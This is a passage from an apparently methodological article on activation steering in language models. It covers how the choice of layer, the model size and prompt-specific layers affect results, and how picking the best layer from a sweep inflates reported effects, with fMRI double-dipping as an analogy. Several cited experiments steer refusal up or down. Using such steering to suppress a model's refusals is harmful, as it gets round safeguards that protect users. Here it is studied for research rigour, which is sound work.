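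Billa measured how much the model's output changes after a small random push at each layer. On arithmetic prompts, a push of a given length moved the output scores about 2.5 times as much at layer 18 as at layer 24, and the effect at layer 25 was larger than at either. A difference-of-means vector partly adjusts for such changes because it comes from the same layer and tends to lengthen as the activations do, but there is no reason to expect it to do so exactly.

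A sweep at one strength therefore can't separate where steering works from where that strength suits the layer. For each feature, Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 36 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, they found no such coefficient for 46% of the features. But when they read the outputs, they saw that a strong push in the opposite direction did change refusals for those features. They concluded that the features needed a larger coefficient than any they had tried. The failure rate alone could have suggested that the features have no influence on refusal.

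### Different behaviours in different models

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared four behaviours in three models of similar size. They calculated how much small changes in the steering vector affect each model's output, and kept only the part of the vector in the directions with the weakest effect. They tested three layers for each model and behaviour. The table gives the best layer, with its relative depth in brackets.

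| Intended effect | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More positive sentiment | 21 (0.75) | 16 (0.50) | 15 (0.47) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (0.50) | 14 (0.44) | 19 (0.59) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (0.36) | 20 (0.63) | 21 (0.66) |
| More refusal | 20 (0.71) | 10 (0.31) | 8 (0.25) |

The best depth varies across both the rows and the columns, but part of this variation comes from the choice of candidate layers. In Mistral, the researchers tried only layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal and only layers 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy, so the best layer for refusal had to be earlier. Refusal in Qwen and Llama allows a fairer comparison, because the candidates were layers 10, 16 and 20 in both models. Qwen did best at layer 20 and Llama at layer 10.

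It is hard to tell how much better the best layers performed than the others. The original table gives a percentage beside each layer, labelled as the share of inputs on which steering pushed the wrong way. In 10 of the 12 cells, that percentage equals the layer's relative depth. For example, layer 20 of 28 has a rate of 71%. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the researchers most likely entered depths instead of error rates. The layer numbers may still be correct, but they deserve less weight because of this apparent error.

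The same experiments show that a layer can look unsuitable because of how the vector was built. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors meant to increase refusal in Qwen lowered it, from 78% to between 36% and 44% depending on the layer. The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay in the most sensitive directions, typically 1% to 5% of its squared length. At the same layers, the cleaned vectors raised refusal to between 88% and 98%. A sweep with the ordinary vectors would have suggested that none of those layers could strengthen refusal, so a sweep identifies the best layer only for the method used to build its vectors.

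### Different prompts in the same model

Even for one behaviour in one model, different prompts can respond best at different layers. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, prove that this is possible using a tiny artificial model in which negative numbers become zero between two layers. The steering vector contains a useful part and a part that can do harm. For some inputs, steering at the earlier layer is better because the harmful part is then set to zero. For other inputs, steering there moves the behaviour the wrong way, and the later layer is better.

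They then measured how often this happens across 13 behaviours, using Tan and colleagues' slope measure. On average, the best layer for an individual prompt was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B, and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen1.5 14B. Steering every prompt at its own best layer increased the average effect by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

Those gains can't be negative, whatever the data look like. If s_i(ℓ) is the effect on prompt i of steering at layer ℓ, then for n prompts

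(1/n) Σ max_ℓ s_i(ℓ) ≥ max_ℓ (1/n) Σ s_i(ℓ)

because each prompt's best layer is at least as good for that prompt as any fixed layer. Suppose one prompt scores 3 at layer 10 and 1 at layer 14, while another scores 0 and 2.5. The best fixed layer is 14, with an average of 1.75. Choosing separately for each prompt gives 2.75, a gain of 57%. Random numbers would also produce a gain, and a user with a new prompt doesn't know its scores in advance.

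Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt's text. On test prompts, using the predicted layer increased the average effect from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama (about 19%) and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen (about 12%). So the variation between prompts is partly predictable, but most of the 55% and 86% gains came from knowing each prompt's best layer in advance.

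In one case, the choice of layer determined whether steering appeared to work. With free-text answers in Llama 2 7B, steering towards safer responses at the best fixed layer had an average effect of −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. With predicted layers, the average effect was 0.857. The share of prompts that moved in the right direction rose only from 48% to 56%, so large gains on some prompts must account for much of the improvement.

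### Model size

In the scaling study of Llama 2, the best layer for steering refusal was later in larger models but stayed at about 0.4 of the total number of layers. This was roughly layer 13 in the 7B model, 16 in the 13B model and 32 in the 70B model. The best layers for increasing and decreasing refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and identical in the 70B model.

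The study also found weaker effects in larger models and summarised them with a curve,

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass almost exactly through three points, so the good fit is no evidence that the relationship holds for other sizes. The decline could also come from the dose, if larger models need a stronger push.

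Other results from the same family don't support a constant fraction. Panickssery and colleagues found that the best layer moved only from 13 in the 7B model to 14 or 15 in the 13B model, so the relative depth fell from 0.41 to between 0.35 and 0.38. Arditi and colleagues, who also studied refusal, selected layer 14 of 32 in the 7B model (a relative depth of 0.44), layer 26 of 40 in the 13B (0.65) and layer 21 of 80 in the 70B (0.26).

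The layers they selected in other model families follow no common trend either. In Qwen, the relative depth of the selected layer rose from 0.63 in the 1.8B model (layer 15 of 24) to 0.78 in the 72B model (layer 62 of 80). In Llama 3, it fell from 0.38 in the 8B model (layer 12 of 32) to 0.31 in the 70B model (layer 25 of 80). In Yi, it barely changed, from 0.63 (layer 20 of 32) to 0.62 (layer 37 of 60).

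Some of this irregularity probably comes from the small validation set, because noise could change the ranking of nearly tied candidates. The selection rule also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only suppress the words that begin a refusal. Layer 62 of 80 is close to that cutoff, and without the rule the selected layer might have been even later.

The way researchers match layers between models can reverse a conclusion about size. Khan and colleagues steered both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, and 12% of features failed to reach the threshold in the smaller model, compared with 3% in the larger, so the larger model looks easier to steer. But layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and only 48% of the way through the larger. In their results at nearly equal relative depths (85% and 86%), 27% of features failed in the smaller model and 46% in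 the larger, so the larger model looks harder to steer.

### Carrying layer 13 to another model

Suppose a researcher has found that steering at layer 13 works well in a 32-layer model and wants to use that result to choose a layer in a new model. They could steer at layer 13 again, or they could keep the relative depth (13/32, or about 0.406) and multiply it by the new model's number of layers.

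| Layers in the new model | Same index | Same relative depth | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Layer 13 (0.46) | 11.4, so layer 11 | 2 layers |
| 40 | Layer 13 (0.33) | 16.3, so layer 16 | 3 layers |
| 80 | Layer 13 (0.16) | 32.5, so layer 32 or 33 | 19 or 20 layers |

The choice of rule may not matter much for the two smaller models, because neighbouring layers often give similar results. The 13B Llama 2 model has 40 layers, and its peak at layer 14 or 15 lies between the two predictions. The Qwen model that Tan and colleagues tested also has 40 layers, but its selected layer, 21, is later than both predictions.

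In an 80-layer model, the two rules give layers in quite different parts of the network. The scaling study's peak for Llama 2 70B supports the relative-depth rule. The layers that Arditi and colleagues selected in the two 70B Llama models, 21 and 25, lie between the two predictions, and their layer 62 in Qwen 72B is far later than both. Relative depth is probably the better starting point for a much deeper model, since layer 13 of 80 is earlier than any of the best layers reported here.

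Both rules can also fail when the behaviour changes. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, Billa found that one-word answers first become readable by the output step in roughly the last quarter of the network, and that A(ℓ) peaks at layer 25 or 26. If steering follows A(ℓ) as closely there as in Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 11 or 13 would have no effect.

Some search is therefore legitimate, and often necessary. Using one fixed layer in every model stops researchers from picking a lucky layer, but it can also produce a false negative, in which steering works in the new model and the experiment misses it. In Billa's London experiment, a researcher who tried only the middle layer would have concluded that Gemma-2-2B can't be steered towards "Paris", although steering nine layers later worked. Before claiming that steering doesn't work in a model, a researcher needs to have tried a reasonable range of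 layers and strengths, because a failure at one setting may not hold at others.

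## How choosing the best of many layers inflates an effect

A wide search makes it less likely that a researcher misses a real effect, but it also gives chance more opportunities to produce a large one. In the running example, the experimenter steered at 32 layers, asked the same 100 questions each time, and found the largest effect, 12 points, at layer 14. The argument that this number is probably too high has four premises:

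- The measured effect at each layer contains noise.
- The experimenter reports layer 14 because its measured effect was the largest.
- The 100 questions that picked layer 14 also supplied the 12 points.
- Readers do not know how many layers the experimenter tried.

Without noise, the layer with the largest measured effect would also have the largest true effect, and there would be no inflation to correct. Researchers can get close to this by testing each layer on many more questions.

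Suppose instead that the experimenter had picked layer 14 for a reason unrelated to the noise in the result, such as having fixed the depth in advance. The 12-point estimate could still be wrong, but it would be about as likely to be too low as too high. Choosing the layer with a different measure on the same questions does not meet this condition. If the experimenter chose the layer by the average probability of the sycophantic answer and then reported the share of sycophantic answers, a lucky set of questions would raise both measures.

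Measuring the effect again on new questions also removes the bias. Layer 14 may have shown the largest effect by luck, but that luck does not carry over to questions that were not used to choose it.

Telling readers about the other 31 layers doesn't make the 12 points any less inflated, but it lets them discount the result. For example, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* discloses that the researchers ran all their Gemma-2-27B experiments at layers 22 and 34, and kept layer 22 because resistance was more common there. If the true effect were the same at both layers and the noise independent, the better result would be too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. Readers can allow for that bias only if they know about the search.

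When the first three premises hold, the reported effect size is too large, and a significance test that treats layer 14 as the only layer tried gives too many false positives. These problems are separate. If steering works at every layer, the claim that it works is correct, but the 12 points are still inflated. A test that accounts for all 32 layers fixes the false-positive rate but doesn't make the 12 points more accurate.

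### When no layer works

Suppose that steering at every layer changes answers without favouring sycophancy, and that the noise at each layer is independent. Each measured effect is then roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard error of 5 points. The average value of the largest of n such draws, in standard errors, is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the normal density at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the n draws can be the largest, and a draw of x is the largest if the other n − 1 fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second-largest draw, the third-largest and so on. Chen and Tyler (1999) offer an approximation that avoids the integral:

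E(n) ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n))

For 32 layers, the integral gives 2.07 and the approximation 2.06. Multiplying 2.07 by the 5-point standard error gives about 10 points. So even if steering has no effect at any layer, the best layer in a sweep will show an apparent effect of about 10 points on average.

A one-sided test at the 5% level counts any effect above about 8 points as significant. A layer with no true effect fails this test 95% of the time, so all 32 fail with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. The chance that at least one passes is

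1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

The 12-point result looks stronger than this, but the search across layers weakens it. Chance alone would produce 62 or more sycophantic answers at a given layer only about 1% of the time, but at one or more of 32 independent layers about 29% of the time.

| Independent results searched | Average best result, in standard errors | Average best result with 100 questions | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
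|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 10% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 7 points | 34% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 10 points | 81% |
| 160 | 2.67 | 13 points | over 99% |
| 960 | 3.23 | 16 points | over 99% |

### Neighbouring layers share their luck

The noise in a real sweep is correlated across layers, because the experimenter asks the same questions at every layer and the residual stream changes only a little from one layer to the next. If steering happens to flip the answer to a question at layer 13, it will probably flip it at layer 14 too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of steering extends across neighbouring layers, so its researchers steered the block of five adjacent layers with the largest total effect on training data.

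If correlation makes the 32 layers behave like 8 independent ones, the average best result falls to about 7 points, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to 34%. The chance of an effect of 12 points or more falls from 29% to 8%. The 8 is illustrative; the real number depends on the model, the questions and the steering strength.

A simple case shows how much correlation this requires. If the noise at every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, the average best result is

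√(1 − ρ) × E(n)

because the shared part of the noise raises or lowers all the layers together and cannot make one of them win. A correlation of 0.53 reduces 2.07 standard errors to 1.42, the figure for 8 independent layers. The shared part can still make the reported effect too high or too low, but this is ordinary sampling error, which would also affect an experiment at a single layer.

Even a large search may inflate the best score only slightly when the scores are correlated. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines the same bias in leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on a shared set of tasks. It compares 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and estimates that the top score of 79.2% was too high by 0.9 percentage points. If all 173 models had been equally good and their scores independent, the formula above would give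 about 4.9 points. The estimated bias is much smaller because the models tend to solve the same tasks and most of them are not close to the top.

Noise that is correlated across layers would produce a smooth hump in a plot of the sweep even if steering did nothing, so a hump around layer 14 is not more convincing than an isolated spike just because it is smooth. Similar peaks across separate sets of questions, like those Panickssery and colleagues found, are better evidence.

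### When some layers do work

Now suppose that steering raises sycophancy by 8 points at five of the layers and has no effect at the other 27. To keep the arithmetic simple, the noise is again independent, with a standard error of 5 points at every layer. The best of the five working layers will show an average of

8 + 1.16 × 5 = 13.8 points

The best result among all 32 layers averages about 14.2 points. This is higher than the average for the best of the five working layers, because a layer with no effect sometimes beats all five. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the average best result falls to about 10.

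With 100 questions, one of the 27 useless layers scores highest about 18% of the time, so the true effect of the chosen layer averages only 6.6 points. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that apply here. The estimate of 14.2 points is 6.2 points too high as a measure of the best available layer, and 7.6 points too high as a measure of the layer the experimenter chose. The difference of 1.4 points, which the paper calls regret, is what the experimenter loses on average by sometimes choosing a layer that does not work. For a paper that reports an effect "at layer 14", the relevant error is 7.6 points.

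Xu and colleagues prove that when several options are tied for best, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. If steering had no effect at any of 32 independent layers, the experimenter would need about 2,700 questions to bring the best layer's apparent effect below 2 points on average.

The bias also shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options, each estimated with a standard error of 1. When the options were equally good, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 on average. When their true values were one standard error apart, the bias was 0.54. At three standard errors apart, it was 0.07, and the best option won 98% of the time. In the running example, three standard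 errors is 15 points, and neighbouring layers rarely differ by that much. A simulation error in the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 at one standard error, which made the bias seem to disappear much faster.

### Strengths, prompts and judges

Testing five strengths at each of 32 layers gives 160 results. If none reflected a real effect and the noise were independent, the best would average 13 points. Adding three ways of wording the prompt and two judges (models that score the answers) gives 960 results and an average best of 16 points. The true figures would be lower because all these runs use the same questions. A modest sweep on a small test set can produce most of the inflation, since going from one result to 32 adds 10 points, while multiplying the number of results by another 30 adds only 6.

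*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a typical search. The researchers first test every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then try four positive and four negative strengths at each of the nine layers centred on the best one. For each layer, they add the largest gains in the positive and negative directions, and they keep the layer with the highest total. In a 32-layer model, the first stage would take 64 steered runs and the second 72. The procedure selects a maximum three times, and each time it favours lucky results. Because the researchers do all of this on validation data, that luck does not carry over to effects they measure on other questions.

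The number of options to compare grows much faster when researchers steer at several layers at once. *TopoSteer* (2026) points out that choosing K of L layers by brute force means comparing every set of K layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three.

Researchers can also test fewer settings by first ranking the layers without steering. Hundia and colleagues compute a score, d′, for each layer and steer only at the layer with the highest score. This takes 5 runs, one for each strength, instead of 110. If steering had no effect and the runs were independent, the average best result would fall from 2.54 standard errors to 1.16. In the most reliable of their three free-text set-ups, this method achieved a median of 89% of the improvement at the best layer in the full sweep. The method may be better than that figure suggests, because the best result in a full sweep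 is partly luck, and even a rule that always picked an equally good layer would tend to fall short of it.

The inflation depends on the noise in each result as well as the number of results. The 5-point standard error includes two kinds of noise. Wang (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025) calls them data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger in comparisons between pairs of models on the same questions. Experimenters can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each question.

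The running example assumes that the unsteered rate is known exactly, but it never is. Wang's rule of thumb is that the difference between two models on the same questions is about as noisy as one model's score, so 5 points remains a reasonable standard error. It may be too high for weak steering, because the steered and unsteered models agree on most questions. If steering changes only 10 of the 100 answers, the standard error of the net change is about 3 points.

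The 5 points leave out two other sources of noise. A judge may score the same free-text answer differently on another run. The steering vector also depends on the examples used to build it, and a different set would have given a slightly different vector at each layer. More test questions do not reduce this second source of noise. Ten thousand questions would measure one vector's effect very precisely, but an experimenter who rebuilt the vectors from new examples might still find a different best layer.

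### The same error in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations of 0.8 or higher between activity in some part of the brain and questionnaire scores. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued that many of these correlations were too high to be credible. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. Given the usual reliability of scans and questionnaires, Vul and colleagues put the limit at about 0.75, even for a perfect underlying relationship.

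Researchers behind 53 of the 55 articles surveyed explained how they had calculated their correlations. In 28 of those 53 articles, they had correlated the questionnaire score with every voxel, selected voxels where the correlation was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 articles. Choosing the best layer from a sweep and reporting its effect from the same data is the same procedure, with layers in place of voxels.

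To show how easily selection inflates an effect, Vul and colleagues compared temperature readings from a weather station on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87.

Selection can also create a difference between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so selection had inflated only one of the two correlations in each region. Similarly, a layer chosen for its effect on sycophancy may seem to affect sycophancy more than other behaviours, even if it does not.

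In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called the practice "double dipping". They checked all 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found it in 57. Another 20 did not give enough detail to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result.

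In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' own data, double dipping produced one false finding and exaggerated a real one. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all the data, then tried to predict from brain activity which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgement they were making. Both predictions were more than 90% accurate, but so were predictions from random numbers. When they selected voxels on separate data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the judgement. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

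A strict significance test during selection does not prevent this inflation. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second comparison should have given a false positive in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it did so in 20.

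In a commentary on the paper by Vul and colleagues, Nichols and Poline (2009) called its argument overstated and said its main points were already familiar in neuroscience. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, a modest effect can pass a strict threshold only if luck makes it look much larger. Similarly, in a steering experiment with 100 questions, a true effect of 5 points reaches significance only if luck adds about 3 more, so a paper that reports only significant effects will overstate them even if it tested a single layer.

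Layer sweeps should usually inflate effects less than these brain studies do, because researchers choose among dozens of layers rather than thousands of voxels. The error is also easier to avoid, since a steering researcher can often get fresh data by running the model on more questions, while a neuroscientist may have to recruit and scan more people.

### Searching the layers of a random network

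Also in 2009, another group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis but deliberately didn't correct for the number of voxels tested, so some voxels seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration in BERT, an older language model. The researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones, so the model had learned nothing about sentiment. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested, at each layer, whether the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with how positive the sentence was. Several combinations of layer and direction showed a significant correlation at the 5% level. A layer sweep that reports every significant layer without correcting for multiple comparisons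 can produce false positives in the same way.

The paper describes this as the easy case, because a standard correction for multiple tests would remove most or all of these results. In a harder case, the researchers trained probes to detect sentiment at every layer of the trained BERT. All of the probes did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is probably because the words themselves reveal much of the sentiment and this information survives even random layers, which more data would not change.

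A random vector could also produce a steering effect at layer 14 that holds up on new questions, so the experimenter also needs to compare the effect with those of null directions.

### Tuning is normal in machine learning

A machine-learning researcher might object that this treats ordinary tuning as a mistake, because people who build steered models also try many layers and use the best one, so they care about how well the best layer performs.

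The objection is right about the choice. Berman and colleagues note that regret depends only on which option a person selects, and in their simulations no correction minimised it better than taking the option with the highest observed result. In his post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman likewise distinguishes the decision, which may be perfectly good, from the estimate of how well it will turn out, which is too optimistic. In the running example, the experimenter should probably steer at layer 14, but users of the steered model will experience that layer's true effect, which is probably less than 12 points.

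Machine learning also has a rule against measuring performance on the data used for tuning. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that researchers widely reject a classifier's accuracy on its own training data as evidence, and that selecting voxels is a simple form of the same fitting, with a weight of one for the voxels kept and zero for the rest. A layer sweep fits a single number, the layer. This usually doesn't cause overfitting with several thousand questions, but with 100 it can add as much as 10 points to the measured effect.

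Selection bias can be large enough to matter even when researchers follow the norms of their field. Xu and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 increases in the top SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 were smaller than the 0.9 points they attributed to selection.

The objection is strongest when nobody presents the best result as a measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. An experimenter who uses a sweep only to pick layer 14 for a proper test can ignore selection inflation until that test.

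## What happens to the winning layer on fresh data

If a researcher chooses a layer using one set of questions and then measures its effect on another, the gap between the two results shows roughly how much of the first result was luck. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the gap was close to zero. In a study that searched the attention heads of Mistral 7B, the best scores shrank by 7% to 53%.

### A frozen layer that kept its effect

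In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj tested four chat models on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. Raj divided the questions for each behaviour into three sets: one to build the vectors, one to choose the layer and one for the final test. The last two sets each had 68 to 300 questions. After the two-stage layer search, Raj chose a steering strength, froze the configuration before running the test and did not revise it after poor results.

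The search picked similar layers for all seven behaviours within each model:

| Model | Layers in the model | Selected layers | Relative depth | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 to 13 | 0.34 to 0.41 | Layer 13, for 5 of 7 behaviours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 0.38 to 0.50 | Layer 13, for 4 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 to 15 | 0.41 to 0.47 | Layer 13, for 6 of 7 |
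| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17 to 19 | 0.61 to 0.68 | Layer 18, for 5 of 7 |

Each behaviour has its own questions, so noise alone would have scattered the chosen layers across the network. The narrow ranges also suggest that some of the spread Azizi and colleagues reported came from their candidate lists, which did not include layer 13 in Mistral for either refusal or sycophancy.

Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and set three different limits on side effects, which gave 109 distinct nonzero-strength settings. These settings moved the average probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 points on the test questions. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and strengths, moved it by about 0.1 points on average.

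The effects held up because they were large compared with the noise. For a typical setting, the validation and test gains differed by 1.9 points. If the two gains have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error s, their average difference should be

2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

so s is about 1.7 points. The average gain of 12.5 points is therefore more than seven standard errors, while the 12 points in the running example are only 2.4.

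The comparison between 12.5 and 12.4 is less precise than 109 settings would suggest, because those settings share 28 choices of layer and seven sets of test questions. An inflation of about one point could have gone unnoticed. Raj also retested only the selected layers, so the results show that steering at layer 13 kept its effect on new questions, but not whether layer 13 would still have beaten layers 12 and 14.

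### Side effects and free text

Steering can damage abilities unrelated to the target behaviour, so Raj allowed a steering strength only if it passed a check on three benchmarks of academic knowledge, science questions and everyday common sense. Under the strictest limit, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to stay above −1 percentage point on all three. After freezing the settings, Raj repeated this check on new benchmark questions.

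The study has 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. At the 1-point limit, Raj's rule left the model unsteered in 32 of them. Of the other 24, 23 kept their behavioural effect on the test questions, but only 9 of the 24 (37.5%) also passed the new capability check. At a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings (73%) passed both tests, and at a 5-point limit 43 of 56 (77%) did.

Raj acknowledges that noise may cause many of the failures at the 1-point limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The model's true accuracy stays the same, but the measured change has a standard error of √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points. The lower end of the confidence interval would average about −1 point, so this harmless setting would fail on any one benchmark about half the time.

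This is another form of selection inflation, because such a setting needs some luck to pass the first check and would need luck again to pass the second. Raj's gains in behaviour held up on new questions because they were far larger than the noise, but a 1-point limit on accuracy is about the size of the noise.

Settings that passed the three benchmarks could still harm other abilities. The settings Raj froze at the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 10 points on average, although with only 64 problems per setting, 42 of the 56 individual changes were within the noise. Raj chose each layer only for its effect on behaviour, so another layer might have steered slightly less and done less damage.

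Raj then built vectors from one of the two topics in the sycophancy questions, politics and research on language technology, and tested them on the other. In the nine cases where steering clearly worked on the original topic, the median setting kept 46.5% of its effect when tested on the new one. Raj had chosen the layers and strengths using questions from both topics, so this loss probably comes more from the vectors than from the layers.

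The clearest failures came when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The averages over the four models were:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
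| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended direction both when steered up and when steered down. Steering meant to increase refusal slightly lowered it, and steering hallucination in either direction raised it. These averages leave out some of the worst failures. Before judging, Raj excluded prompts where Llama 3.1's steered answers did not end within 4,096 tokens, which removed 7 of 24 prompts when steering refusal down and 5 of 24 when steering hallucination up.

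Raj chose all the layers using two-choice questions and did not try others on free text. A different layer might have worked better, or these vectors may control free text poorly at every layer. Hundia and colleagues had more success in free text with layers chosen by their d′ score, though the success varied across their set-ups. Another of their measures predicted which individual multiple-choice questions would respond to steering, but it did not work in free text. They recommend that methods developed on multiple-choice questions also be tested on free text.

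### A search whose winners shrank

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, reports weaker results on fresh data. The study reads activations and patches them, which means overwriting them with activations from other prompts. It is only indirect evidence about steering because it does not add steering vectors. But like a layer sweep, it searches many locations in a model and keeps the best.

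Robbani tested whether Mistral 7B's internal arrangement of demographic groups matches their real differences of opinion. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 and Republicans aged 50 to 64, Robbani calculated how differently they had answered Pew Research Center surveys, then gave the model a prompt describing each group and measured the distance between the two activations. A high correlation between the two sets of distances means that groups with similar opinions also have similar activations.

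Robbani calculated this correlation for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and kept the highest. To correct for the search, Robbani remeasured the correlation in two ways. The first was to choose the head using three wordings of the prompt and score it on a fourth. The second was to choose the head on a random half of the groups, score it on the other half, and take the median over 200 repetitions.

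| Attributes that define the groups | Best of 1,024 heads | On a new wording | On new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The correlation for age and party fell by 15% to 20%, and the correlation for race and religion fell by 29% to 53%. The new-wording estimates are the weaker check because they reuse the same groups and survey answers, so any chance fit to that data would still inflate them. The new-groups estimates may be slightly too low, because using only half the groups to choose a head makes a poor choice more likely.

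To see what chance could produce, Robbani shuffled the labels on the survey data 2,000 times and found the best head each time. The best head's correlation averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the pair of attributes, and its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46. All six real correlations were above the 95th percentile for their pair. So the model probably reflects real differences of opinion for every pair, but the winning correlations overstate how closely it does.

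Robbani ran the patching experiment at each of 32 layers, replacing the output of all the attention heads at the words naming a person's group with their output from a prompt about another group. Robbani then measured how far the model's predicted survey answers moved towards the other group's real answers. For each pair of attributes, Robbani used 12 pairs of groups and asked 20 questions per pair of groups, which gave 240 results per layer.

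For three of the six attribute pairs, the layer with the largest average shift failed a max-statistic test. In two of those cases, a layer with a smaller but steadier shift passed. For race and religion, layer 7 failed with a shift of 0.0030, while layer 1 passed with a shift of 0.0010. For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest shifts, but only layer 8 passed. For education and income, which had the largest shift in the study, no layer passed.

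Even the layers that passed are doubtful, because this test treats all 240 results as independent, although the 20 questions about the same pair of groups have related errors. When Robbani averaged the questions within each pair of groups and tested across the 12 pairs, no winning layer passed for any of the six pairs of attributes.

In one result, the p-value depends heavily on whether the layer is treated as found by search or fixed in advance. For race and ideology, the winning layer was 11, with a p-value of 0.066 after correction for the search over 32 layers. But Robbani had already singled out layer 11 in the attention-head study, before running the sweep. If layer 11 is treated as fixed in advance, the same shift in the same data has a p-value of 0.002, which remains significant after correction for the 12 fixed-layer tests in the study.

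### Why one result held and the others shrank

Raj and Robbani measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly, but the number of candidates searched is probably not the main reason they differ. By chance alone, the best of 32 independent candidates scores about 2.1 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 1,024 only about 3.2. Robbani's patching sweep also covered 32 layers, as many as Raj searched in three of the four models, and its winning layers held up worse on fresh data than the winning attention heads did.

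The number of examples explains more. Raj chose each layer using at least 68 questions and recorded a probability for each question, which is less noisy than counting answers. Robbani compared 18 to 33 groups in the attention-head search and 12 pairs of groups in the sweep. The 18 groups defined by age and party form 153 pairs, but each group appears in 17 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 153 independent observations would.

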